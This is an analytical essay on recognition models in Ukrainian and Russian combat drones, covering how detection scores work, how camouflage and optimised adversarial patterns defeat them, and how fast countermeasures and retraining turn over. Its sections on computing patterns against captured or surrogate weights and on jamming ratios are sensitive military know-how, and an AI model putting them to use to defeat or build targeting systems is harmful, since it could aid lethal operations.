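# Model retraining and the shelf life of adversarial attacks in wartime: evidence from Ukraine

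## What does a drone's recognition model do, and how can it be fooled?

Russia and Ukraine have been in a full-scale war since February 2022, and small drones now cause many of the deaths. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which carries a camera and an explosive charge while a pilot steers it by the video feed. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone firm The Fourth Law, expects Ukraine to build more than 7 million of them in 2026 (quoted in Kakissis, 2026, *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*).

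Some of these drones carry a recognition model, which is a trained neural network that finds or classifies objects in a camera image or other signal. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable constants called weights. Engineers train it by running it on labelled examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs match the labels. Soldiers targeted by the drones try to make the model fail with paint, nets and decoys. An adversarial attack is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong.

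In machine learning, the "attacker" is whoever fools the model. Here that is often the crew of the truck that the drone is about to hit, so it is clearer to call whoever operates the recognition model the hunting side and whoever tries to make it fail the hiding side. Both armies do both. Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat* reports that people in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city under Russian drone attack, have hung plastic sheets around the fuel tanks at petrol stations to mislead the drones' cameras.

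### What the model does in flight

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers, divides target recognition into three steps. The software scans the image for objects of interest (detection), identifies what each one most likely is (classification), and follows it from frame to frame (tracking). ZIR, a kit about the size of a bar of soap that fits most strike drones, does all of this on board. Its makers trained it on open-source data to recognize infantry, cars, trucks, artillery and tanks. CSIS reports a lock-on distance of 1 km and a precision of roughly 90 cm, against targets moving at up to 64 km/h.

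NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight in which a pilot and software shared control of a drone. The pilot, from The Fourth Law, chose a car that a colleague was driving down a dirt road and waited for a red flash on his monitor showing that the drone had locked on. He let go of the control stick, and the onboard computer steered the drone to the car. The company's system takes over for the last 500 metres of a flight.

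Interceptors, the drones Ukraine uses against Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones, run similar software. On some interceptors, it helps the operator lock on to a target in the sky and track it, according to РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект допомагає знищувати "Шахеди"*. The training data is expensive. Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine’s Drone War*, a report for the Hudson Institute, writes that interceptor makers need thousands of labelled real images of the target from many angles.

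Locking on to a target and recognising it are separate abilities. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes drones that memorise an image of a target and follow it, but cannot tell targets apart without a human. Such a tracker has no category "truck" for a painted pattern to disturb, so an attack that turns "truck" into "no truck" only makes sense against a model that searches the image for trucks. Camouflage can still break a tracker's lock, and sometimes the lock breaks by itself. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment into a pile of debris.

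### Why both armies wanted it

A pilot steers an ordinary FPV drone by radio, and the radio link tends to fail close to the target. CSIS describes Russian jammers that drown out the control signal within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, and larger stations that reach much further. Hills and buildings also cut the link, and Ukrainian jamming regularly disrupts Ukrainian drones. A drone that locks on to its target from 1 km away no longer needs the link by the time it enters the smaller jamming zone.

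CSIS reports that the software raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Its interviewees include firms that sell these systems, so it seems wise to discount the figures somewhat. The low baseline also makes the improvement look larger than it would be for highly skilled pilots, who succeed 30–50 percent of the time by hand, according to the same study. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War called the technology "raw" in May 2025, after almost two years of testing, and complained that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, half the distance CSIS gives for ZIR.

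In 2024 and early 2025, both armies also turned to an alternative to recognition models, drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable. Jammers cannot disrupt the cable link, and the drones needed no new software. A human pilot identifies the target, so a pattern computed to defeat a neural network has no special effect.

### Who authorises the strike

In most cases, a human still selects the target. CSIS found that last-mile guidance, the software that flies the final approach, starts once the operator has confirmed the target. The Fourth Law's test chief told NPR that humans select the target. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian missile and drone maker Fire Point, said much the same in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. Her firm uses two arrangements. With a "man in the loop", a person takes part in the critical decision. With a "man on the loop", the system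 carries out some stages alone while a person watches and can step in.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. Purchase figures support this. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, compared with nearly 2 million drones of all kinds, or about half a percent. NPR reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were flying The Fourth Law's autonomous drone by October 2026, though we can infer little from that about how many were in the air. Kasapoğlu, writing in mid-2026, still found AI mostly confined to assisted navigation, target lock and terminal guidance, with a human flying or supervising. So lock-on has spread since the Institute's assessment, but its caution about full autonomy still mostly applies.

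There are a growing number of exceptions. Kasapoğlu names the V2U, a Russian strike drone that appears to pick its own targets. *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reported on 3 July 2026 that Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, had warned that Russia had begun mass use of an autonomous version of its cheap Molniya drone over Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that one of them killed three people near a petrol station three days later, the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has attributed to such a system.

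Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's link, about six flew together without transmitting, and each wreck held a small Nvidia computer. The experts believe that an operator programs in a place, such as a petrol station, and the software then chooses something there to hit, such as propane tanks. This is a fairly strong inference, but it is drawn from wreckage. Ukraine is also testing target-selecting systems in Crimea, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone in Ukrainian service that can work with or without a pilot. When no pilot is watching, nobody can spot a truck that the model misses.

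### From pixels to a detection

Take one frame from a drone's camera, with an army truck on a dirt road. If the frame is 640 pixels wide and 640 high, the computer holds it as 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 numbers, the brightness of red, green and blue at each point on a scale from 0 to 255. The model multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using the weights from training. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to arrangements such as wheels under a box. At the end, for each of several thousand candidate rectangles in the frame, the model produces a raw number *z* for each category it knows. A common way to turn *z* into a confidence score *s* between 0 and 1 is

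$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the model gives the rectangle around the truck an invented value of *z* = 1.9 for "truck". The standard formula converts this to a score of 0.87. The score measures how closely the pixels match what the model learned to associate with the label, not an 87 percent chance that the object is a truck, and unusual objects can also score high.

The engineers then choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the software draws a box and reports a truck only if the score is above it. If the crew throws a net over the truck and *z* drops to −0.4, the score falls to 0.40 and the software reports nothing, although a person looking at the same frame might still spot the truck at once. The hunting side could lower the threshold to 0.3 to detect the truck again, but the software would then also report every shed and haystack that scores 0.35. Decoys exploit this kind of false detection.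 An inflatable tank works because it looks enough like the training images to score above the threshold.

### Three ways to make it fail

The oldest way to fool the model is to hide from the drone's sensor. Smoke, fog, a barn, or darkness (if the drone has only a daylight camera) keeps the truck out of the image. Retraining doesn't help because the camera never recorded the truck, so the side hunting it needs a different sensor or angle.

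A truck in full view can also be out of distribution, meaning that it looks unlike the examples the model was trained on. Kasapoğlu reports that Russian forces keep adding cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, which degrades Ukrainian models trained on static data. Such attacks are improvised by people who need no knowledge of the model, and whether they work is partly luck. The remedy is to photograph the new look, label the images and train on them. To test for such changes, the Ukrainian team behind Avengers, a system that picks out Russian equipment in drone footage, keeps a separate set of images showing the same tank in other colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. CSIS lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for target recognition and also credits AI with seeing through them. Both can be true if the trouble comes from new disguises and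 the success from ones already in the training set.

An optimised attack is a pattern that someone has computed against a model. The designer starts with the truck image, runs it through the model and reads off the score. Calculus then gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change lowers that score. The designer nudges the pattern that way, runs the model again, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. In symbols, the search is for the pattern δ that solves

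$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\,s_w\big(t(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

where *x* is the truck image, *s_w* is the truck score from a model with weights *w*, and *t* is a random change of distance, angle or light. The designer averages over *t* because a drone could come from anywhere.

The method is strong because small effects add up. If one step of brightness in one pixel lowers *z* by 0.002, then one step in each of 1,000 pixels lowers it by 2, which takes the truck's score from 0.87 to about 0.48, below the threshold. Paint on a real truck is much less precise than changes to pixels in a file, since mud, shadow and a cheap camera blur fine detail. The method's weakness is that the pattern is computed for one set of weights, *w*, and is not guaranteed to work on another.

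To run this procedure directly, the hiding side needs the model's weights (white-box access), which it can get from a crashed drone. Meduza reports that the Nvidia computer from the Zaporizhzhia attack was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view its terrain images and the code that showed which kinds of target it was trained to attack. A drone that flies without a link has to carry its weights on board, so an unencrypted module probably exposes those too. Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software partly to prevent this, according to CSIS.

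If the hiding side doesn't have the model's weights, it can train a surrogate model as a stand-in and compute the pattern against that. The attack then has to transfer, meaning that a pattern built on one model must also fool a different model or version. CSIS notes that Ukrainian developers rely on open-source vision models, and some of them train on public footage. Russian engineers can download much of the same material, which should make their surrogate closer to the real model, though it is hard to know from outside how close.

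### Versions and clocks

Retraining means training a model again, either from scratch or from its existing weights (fine-tuning). This produces a new model version, a set of trained weights that stays in the field until the next version replaces it. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers prefer small models and small datasets because they can update them quickly, and that they retrain often to keep up with decoys and camouflage. Retraining helps a model recognise improvised disguises by supplying the examples it lacked. It also changes *w*, which could make an optimised pattern less effective even if no patterned truck appears in the new data. It is an open question whether an ordinary update changes *w* enough to have this effect.

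Suppose the hiding side sends out its first patterned trucks on 1 March. The hunting side notices, collects images, retrains, and by 25 March most of its drones carry a model that withstands the pattern. The response time is 24 days. It runs until most drones carry the new model, because drones with the old version are still fooled. The pattern's shelf life runs from its first use until it no longer gives a useful advantage, which here is probably also about 25 March. It could be shorter if pilots go back to steering by eye, or longer if many old drones stay in use. If the hiding side has a new pattern that works by 10 April, its refresh time, the time it needs to replace a failed attack with a working one, is 16 days.

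People who expect model updates to outpace attacks point out that one new file can go to every drone of a type, while somebody has to repaint each truck. If both sides change their equipment every few weeks, a pattern optimised against one version of a model may soon be used against a different version, in which case optimising it is hardly worth the effort.

The rival view is that the hiding side can replace attacks as fast as the hunting side replaces models. The hiding side can also retrain a surrogate model and compute new patterns in software, and an improvised disguise, such as the stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in 2026, costs little more than the paint. The hunting side cannot photograph a disguise before it is used, so it starts each round at a disadvantage.

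## How fast do countermeasures turn over in Ukraine?

Analysts usually estimate that the cycle of measure and countermeasure in Ukraine takes between two weeks and three months. Most of these estimates are impressions, and analysts don't all mean the same thing by a cycle. The estimates also concern radios, jammers, guided shells and airframes rather than recognition models. They show how quickly the two armies can change their equipment, but are only weak evidence of how long a disguised truck would stay hidden.

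### What the estimates count

Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones at the American research organisation CNA, comes closest to defining his terms. In *The Drone War Over Ukraine (w/ Samuel Bendett)*, a 2025 interview from the Center for the National Interest, he said that a technological advantage lasts three weeks to three months before its owner has to change something. The journalist David Axe, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports Bendett's range that summer as two weeks to three months. Axe also cites the war correspondent David Kirichenko, who thinks a few months is typical and a few weeks possible, for example when Russian units experiment with new frequencies to escape jamming.

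Axe writes of a cycle of "just a few weeks", but he also says that technology in Ukraine evolves 12 times faster than in an American development cycle of three or four years, which works out at three or four months. The inconsistency doesn't weaken his argument, but it is an example of how loosely people use these numbers.

Bendett considers an advantage over when the other side either counters it or copies it. But copying a disguise does not stop it from working. If Russia paints its trucks in a pattern that fools Ukrainian drones and Ukraine then copies the pattern, the Russian trucks are no easier to find. His range may therefore understate the shelf life of adversarial attacks.

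Several of the older figures trace back to the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. In RUSI's *UK firm supports Ukrainian armed forces in drone tech race* (2024), its research fellow Nick Reynolds spoke of a learning cycle of maybe six weeks. In the same month, March 2024, Patt (2024) testified to a US House subcommittee that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing, and that a new weapon has about two weeks at peak efficiency before countermeasures emerge. Patt, a software specialist at the Hudson Institute, credits these examples to Jack Watling of RUSI, so his testimony and Reynolds's remark are probably not independent. A weapon's efficiency starts to decline after those two weeks, but the weapon could remain useful for much longer.

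Breaking Defense reports that equipment needs an upgrade about every eight weeks, according to Ukrainian and NATO experts at a conference of the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare.

Drone makers tend to measure how long a change takes them, which is closer to the refresh time. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Oleksandra Molloy's study for the Australian Army, draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and engineers. Molloy gives four to six weeks for a major modification to a long-range strike drone, with smaller changes in between, and writes that FPV drones change faster. One interviewee said that things changed every week.

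*Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) puts the average innovation loop at six months, but that figure comes from the director of one company that makes naval drones, who gave it in March 2025. The article also cites Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the drone maker TAF Industries, for the claim that Ukrainian firms iterate weekly. Yakovenko was answering a German arms executive who had compared Ukrainian drone development to playing with Legos, so he had reason to choose a flattering number. A firm might also release a new version each week while last month's is still effective.

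The newest general estimate is from Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, who writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that innovation cycles often last months or weeks, and in some cases days. This estimate is hard to dispute but not much use for planning. The dated sequences below are more informative.

### Radio frequencies against jammers

Jammers do best near the target because they are then much closer to the drone than its pilot is. In open air, with similar antennas, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is

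$$\frac{J}{S}=\frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

where *P_J* and *P_S* are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and *d_J* and *d_S* are their distances from the drone. Suppose both transmit at the same power, and the drone is 5 km from its pilot and 200 m from the jammer. The jamming is then 25² = 625 times stronger than the signal. No portable transmitter can make up that difference, so the pilot's best chance is to use a frequency that the jammer does not cover.

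In the first year of the full-scale war, both armies relied on commercial quadcopters that used a standard frequency. According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, operators of the Chinese-made Mavic received new firmware (the software built into a device) that let them change frequency only months after jamming began.

By 2023, FPV drones mostly used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Russian soldiers with portable jammers brought down large numbers of them. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”* summarises a RUSI analysis that found at least one major Russian jamming system for every 10 km of front. The monthly figure of 10,000 covers drone losses from all causes.

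In spring 2024, Ukrainian programmers distributed two pieces of firmware, MILELRS for the radio link and MILBETA for the flight controller. Both are modified versions of free civilian software and run on the cheap parts soldiers already had. They encrypt the link, switch channels automatically and let a drone carry more than one receiver. According to Schwennesen and his colleagues, Russian units suddenly found that jamming the control signal no longer brought drones down, so they turned to jamming the video signal instead.

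Ukraine and Russia have since spread their FPV links across more of the spectrum. Molloy gives a range of roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz for 2024 and 2025. That range is 900 megahertz wide, compared with 47 between the two older bands. A jammer that spread the same power evenly over the whole range would put about a nineteenth as much into any one frequency. An army therefore needs many more jammers, and Molloy reports that coverage along the front still has gaps.

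Schwennesen visited a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026 and reports in *Eyewitness to war* that the MILELRS control link still resisted Russian jamming almost two years after its introduction. Video was still the weak point. Most frontline FPV drones sent analogue video, which is easy to detect and overpower. Digital video resists jamming better, but it costs more and delays the picture. In a fast attack, a delay of 20 milliseconds is acceptable, but 100 may cause a miss. Ukrainians therefore kept analogue video and moved the signal above 7 gigahertz, into a band full of satellite traffic, where it is harder to detect.

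Schwennesen plainly admires Ukrainian engineers, so I would discount his praise of MILELRS a little. His finding that Russian video jamming still worked is more credible because it goes against his sympathies. In his account, channels change all the time, but one Ukrainian countermeasure and one Russian one had each lasted close to two years.

The Russians recovered the Ukrainian firmware and studied it for their own use. A radio protocol can stay secure after its code is captured because its users can change the encryption keys, but a recognition model has no key to change, so captured weights stay useful until a new version replaces them.

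Some delays were organisational. The Russian developer Aleksandr Barashkov identified the need for an encrypted protocol in 2023, before Ukraine rolled out its own at scale. Russian procurement officials at first mocked his version, though it later performed well in the Kursk campaign. In other cases, Russian developers adapted the same open-source programs as the Ukrainians, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*.

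### The Excalibur shell against satellite jamming

Patt also told Congress about Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation signals, which are faint by the time they reach the ground. He said it hit its targets 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its electronic warfare.

A confidential study by Ukrainian researchers gives hit rates that don't quite match his. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* summarises the study, which the Washington Post obtained. The study covers nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells that Ukrainian crews fired from M777 howitzers around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of confirmed hits fell from a high of 55 percent in January to 7 percent in July and 6 percent in August.

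So Patt's end point is right, but the fall took about seven months rather than six weeks, and it started lower. To compare the two speeds, suppose that the hit rate fell by a constant proportion each week. The time it takes to halve is

$$h = t\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(p_0/p_1)}$$

where the rate falls from *p₀* to *p₁* over a time *t*. Patt's figures give a halving time of about 12 days. The Ukrainian study gives about nine and a half weeks, more than five times as long.

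The two accounts might still describe different things, since Watling, Patt's source, may have meant one part of the front or one steep part of the decline. But a shell that hit 55 percent of the time in January 2023, after at least a month in use, cannot have fallen permanently to 6 percent within six weeks of its first use. The six-week version probably shouldn't be cited as proof that weapons expire in weeks.

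The Ukrainian series has weaknesses too. Sun Journal, which carried the Washington Post's article, adds that crews fired fewer shells late in the study and that many of those went unobserved. Only confirmed hits count, so if observers saw half the impacts, a true hit rate of 12 percent would appear as 6 percent. Kyiv Post points to the crews, who must program each shell carefully before firing it. Gunners who skipped steps to save time would have missed more often even without jamming.

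There is little doubt about the general pattern, in which weapons work well at first and then lose effectiveness as Russian forces adapt. The Japan Times (2024) describes two confidential Ukrainian reports on weapons that followed it, Excalibur and the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb, a guided glide bomb fired from the ground. Two artillery commanders said that Ukraine's military had stopped using both. In March 2023 a Ukrainian air force spokesperson praised the accuracy of the JDAM-ER, a guided bomb with wings, and American documents leaked a month later described worries about jamming. This is weak evidence of a faster decline because, as RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* notes, exact information on the bomb's effectiveness had not become public.

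Patt blames Excalibur's decline on the fact that nobody adapted its software while Russian jamming operators adapted theirs. A recognition model that nobody retrains would be in a similar position. Even without software updates, the shell took several months to become nearly useless, according to Ukrainian figures.

### Shahed drones against interceptors

The contest over Russia's long-range Shahed drones has moved more slowly. Russia has used these Iranian-designed aircraft routinely since late 2022 and now builds them itself under the name Geran. At first, Ukrainian troops listened for the engines with networked mobile phones fixed to poles and trees. Ukraine shot the drones down with guns and missiles, although a missile can cost many times more than a Shahed, which Molloy prices at 35,000 dollars.

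Around 2023, a Ukrainian drone instructor suggested flying small drones into enemy drones in mid-air, but the soldiers who heard the idea thought it impossible. In February 2024, a Ukrainian unit destroyed a fixed-wing drone with a first-person-view (FPV) drone for the first time. Interceptors that find their target with onboard machine vision came later. Meduza reported in July 2026 that they had been introduced more than a year earlier. An interceptor costs between 1,000 and 5,000 dollars, which reversed the economics of shooting down drones.

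Russia meanwhile sent more drones. CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, using Ukrainian air force data, shows that launches rose from an average of about 130 a week before September 2024 to a peak of about 1,100 a week within six months. Most of that rise came before machine-vision interceptors were common, so it was hardly a response to them. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) also describes how Russia changed its use of the drones to avoid countermeasures, and Bendett mentions the cheaper Gerbera drones that fly alongside them to overwhelm the defence.

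By May 2026, according to Molloy, Ukraine was intercepting 92 percent of these drones. That figure combines guns, missiles, jamming and interceptors, without a breakdown. At 1,100 launches a week, 88 drones still get through. At the old rate of 130 a week, about as many would have got through if Ukraine had missed two in three. Russia has kept its campaign going against a much better defence largely by buying more of the same drones.

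Machine-vision interceptors entered service about 16 months after the first interception and more than two years after the first Shahed raids. Both sides no doubt made small adjustments much faster. But the basic Shahed design was still worth launching after more than three years, and the interceptor was still improving more than two years after its first success. Russia could exploit the interceptors' short range, need for many trained crews and dependence on cameras. Russia's own interceptor, the Yolka, reportedly works less well when it flies into the sun.

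### Fibre-optic drones, nets and chaff

Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable are the clearest exception to the idea that everything becomes obsolete within three months. One of Molloy's interviewees said his company built one in 2022, but 500 metres of cable cost 1,000 dollars. On 7 March 2024, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, documented Russian FPV drones using fibre in combat. According to Molloy, Ukrainians had replicated them a week later, presumably because some already had prototypes. Bendett dates the Russian breakthrough to August 2024, when Russia fielded the drones in large numbers in its Kursk region.

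The drones stayed useful even though, by Bendett's definition, the Russian advantage could have ended after a week, when Ukraine copied it. In July 2026, 28 months after Beskrestnov's report, Meduza still described them as hard to detect or suppress electronically. Their range has also grown. Molloy gives 15 to 25 km as typical in January 2026, and later reports give 40 to 50 km.

The fiber-optic cable remains effective for longer because the drone no longer relies on radio frequencies, where a change by one side tends to prompt a change by the other. Hiding a truck in a barn works in much the same way, since it keeps the truck out of the images that recognition models analyze.

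Soldiers have had modest success with physical countermeasures against fibre-optic drones. Ukrainian troops in Kursk fired shotguns at drones that were flying slowly through trees to avoid snagging their cables. The cable spool is also heavy, so the drones can carry less explosive. These drawbacks have existed from the start, and neither side seems to have made them much worse.

Nets also work physically, catching a drone regardless of its radio or software. Soldiers in eastern Ukraine hang them over supply roads, and a separate CEPA article reports a shortage of netting at the front. The shortage is weak evidence that nets work, because it shows demand and not how many drones they stop. Still, soldiers would be unlikely to keep putting up nets if drones routinely got through them. The Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine's long-range drones using chaff, clouds of tiny metal-coated particles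 that confuse radar. Aircraft and warships have used chaff since the Second World War. A countermeasure like this can lose its value and regain it when the enemy comes to rely on radar again.

### Settings, firmware, hardware and tactics

How quickly each side can adapt depends largely on what it has to change, and settings are the quickest to change. MILELRS can switch channels automatically in flight, or a pilot can switch them by hand. Someone outside the army may also control the setting. In February 2026, Ukraine restricted Russia's use of the Starlink satellite internet service on its long-range drones, which required no new equipment at the front.

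New firmware takes longer to write, but copying it takes little effort. Patt claims that Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieve about 50 percent efficiency with their drones, while units that depend on companies and longer supply chains struggle to reach 20 percent. He doesn't define efficiency, and units that attract programmers probably also have better pilots and more money. Still, the gap is large enough that some of it may come from faster updates.

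The speed of hardware changes varies most. In February 2024, a Ukrainian unit asked Evolve Dynamics, a British drone company, for a design that would make its equipment safer for the pilot. Staff worked out how to separate the radio box from the controller and sent instructions, and the unit adopted the change within 24 hours of asking, according to The Star's *Helping to keep Ukraine’s drones in the sky* (2024). A single unit can make a change like this with a soldering iron, but changing the equipment of a whole army takes much longer.

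Tactics can change overnight, but their benefits often depend on conditions that the other side can remove. Axe reports that Russian armoured vehicles began moving under thick fog in October 2025, when most Ukrainian drones had daylight cameras. In early November they broke through the lines around Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras, which see through fog, to a significant share of its small drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four a day by the end of the year.

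The timing fits Axe's explanation, but territory is a crude measure of what a camera can see, and Russia also had 35,000 soldiers killed or wounded that month. If he is right, the fog advantage lasted between one and two months. Thermal cameras already existed, so Ukraine spent that time putting them on drones.

The gap between a first working example and wide use shows up in most of these cases:

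| Change | First working example | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Radio channel | During a flight | Immediately, if the drone has the firmware |
| Thermal cameras against fog | Already available | Within weeks, by late 2025 |
| Interceptor drones | February 2024 | 2025 |
| Fibre-optic drones | 2022 | 2024–2025 |

An estimate of the countermeasure cycle based on first examples will be much shorter than one based on wide use. Response time depends on wide use, so the hardware record suggests that the cycle shouldn't be counted from the first successful test. Software might go from first example to wide use faster, depending on how it reaches drones already in the field.

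### Do stockpiled drones go out of date?

Stockpiling drones looks like a poor investment if their radios become obsolete after three months. If an army bought a year's supply and used it evenly, three quarters of the drones would be obsolete by the time it flew them.

I know of no published test of drones that have come out of storage, so the evidence here is indirect. Patt's three months is how long a radio lasts before someone reprograms or replaces it. If a stored drone only needs reprogramming, a technician can load new firmware and send it out. MILELRS spread quickly in part because it ran on parts that soldiers already had. Old drones are harder to update when links move to a band that their radios and antennas cannot use, because someone has to open the drone and change parts. This was probably true of many drones when links moved from 868 and 915 megahertz to 300 or 400.

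Adapting weapons is easier with the designs Ukraine favours. RUSI (2025) describes them as flexible and often modular, which it says allows rapid adaptation. An airframe, motors and battery don't become obsolete because Russia has a new jammer. Sealed weapons are much harder to adapt. Excalibur is probably the best documented case of a stockpile losing its value, and gunners could do nothing to restore it. Stored fibre-optic drones should be safe from jammers, though their cables may be shorter than those on newer drones.

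A drone stockpile seems to need regular work, and whoever buys a million drones should also pay for the people who will keep updating them. But I think the claim that stockpiled drones are worthless within months is wrong for most drones that someone can still modify. A stored recognition model presumably becomes less accurate too, but only as fast as targets change their appearance, and a drone with old weights could still find an undisguised tank.

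### Is the cycle getting shorter?

The estimates show no clear trend over time. Reynolds said six weeks in March 2024. In 2025 Bendett said up to three months, and the naval drone maker said six months. In 2026 Molloy reported four to six weeks for major changes to long-range drones, and Zagorodnyuk gave a range of days to months. Molloy's interviewee who spoke of weekly changes was describing how often something changed, which rises with the number of drones, firms and units even if each countermeasure lasts as long as before. Ukraine had seven companies producing drones in 2022 and more than 500 by 2025.

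There is also good reason to suspect that the published figures lean towards the fast cases, because many of the people who give them want to persuade someone. Patt was arguing for faster military software when he told the six-week version of the Excalibur story, and Zagorodnyuk was urging NATO to adapt. Bendett warns that each side publicises its successes and hides its failures. Schwennesen and his colleagues give the example of Ukrainian deep strikes, where footage suggests a very effective campaign but a RUSI assessment from December 2025 found that fewer than 10 percent of the munitions reached their targets.

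Even honest observers would tend to underestimate how long countermeasures last, because the ones that keep working never appear in a list of replacements. Suppose ten countermeasures are in use at the start of a year. Five still work in December, while the other five, and each of their replacements, fail after four weeks. An observer who lists the replacements will record 65, each after four weeks, and reasonably report a four-week cycle. Correcting for this would require recording when each countermeasure first appeared and including those that still work, as medical researchers do with patients who are alive when a study ends.

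Turnover looks slower in the cases with dates. Excalibur took about seven months to decline, MILELRS was still working after almost two years, and fibre-optic drones were still hard to stop after 28 months. But that list is biased too, because journalists and researchers write about the things that mattered and rarely record a frequency that worked for nine days. My guess is that a few weeks is about right for a radio setting or another detail that the enemy can counter with a similar change, and much too short for a countermeasure that forces the enemy to build something new.

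## How long does it take to retrain a model and get it onto the drones?

An engineer with labelled images can retrain a small recognition model in a day or less. Getting the new version onto most drones takes much longer. Somebody has to notice that the old version is failing, find pictures of whatever fooled it, check the new version and load it onto drones that may already be in a dugout. People still do most of this work. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that operators have to modify and train a drone's model before it can work in a new or complex environment.

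No Ukrainian developer seems to have published a measured time for the whole process of retraining a model and getting it onto drones. The best measurements come from the US Navy's work on detecting mines rather than trucks.

### Noticing that detections have dropped

A recognition model that misses a truck draws no box around it and gives no error message. A pilot watching the video may see the truck anyway and tell the manufacturer, but a drone that flies without a link and finds nothing leaves little evidence of what went wrong.

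One possible sign is a fall in the average detection rate. Ukraine already runs recognition software on the video that reaches DELTA, the army's shared digital map of the battlefield. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, this software detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. Suppose that the figure holds for trucks and that a new paint scheme cuts it to 30 percent. If one truck in ten wears the paint, the average falls only from 70 to 66 percent. An average measured on *n* trucks also varies by chance, with a standard error of

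$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the true detection rate. A fall of four points exceeds two standard errors only after analysts have checked about 525 trucks, including the ones that the model missed and a person had to find by eye.

Looking at the painted trucks alone is much quicker. If the model could still find 70 percent of them, it would find three or fewer out of ten only about 1 percent of the time. Roughly ten painted trucks are therefore enough to show a large drop in detection, if somebody has noticed the paint. People should quickly notice obvious disguises such as stripes, but they could go weeks without noticing a pattern that they mistake for mud.

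Monitoring software can help with this step. Fiddler AI, an American company that supplies such tools to the Navy's mine programme, tracks embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes from each image while processing it. If the embeddings of field images drift away from those of the training images, engineers can see that something has changed before anyone labels the new images. The method needs images from the field, which underwater vehicles can bring back. A Ukrainian firm would have to rely on recorded video because exploding drones don't return.

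### Collecting the images

Ukrainian firms can train models on two state platforms. The better known is the Brave1 Dataroom, which Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, opened in January 2026. It is a secure environment, built on software from the American company Palantir, where firms train and test models on military data. The Dataroom started with aerial targets rather than trucks. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes the contents at launch as visual and thermal images of these targets, including Shahed-type drones, from material that soldiers had collected. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* adds that the images cover different types of target, weather, times of day and sensors.

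Ukrainian defence developers can apply for access to the Brave1 Dataroom but must first pass a security check. The defence journalist Elisabeth Gosselin-Malo reported at the launch that only Ukrainian industry could use it, mainly because the training data was sensitive. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models* mentions that Ukraine might later use it to share battle-tested algorithms with allies. More than 100 companies had access by June 2026.

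Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, wrote that the platform would expand to other areas but that it was focusing for now on "the most urgent task", stopping Shahed-type drones. A firm that wanted pictures of a newly painted Russian truck was therefore unlikely to find them on the platform.

The other platform, Avengers Labs, holds the images of ground targets. The team behind DELTA developed it, and it has about 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aircraft, mostly from DELTA. The team keeps adding more. The ministry's list doesn't mention trucks, but the platform probably includes them, because the Avengers team began in 2022 by tracking Russian equipment on roads.

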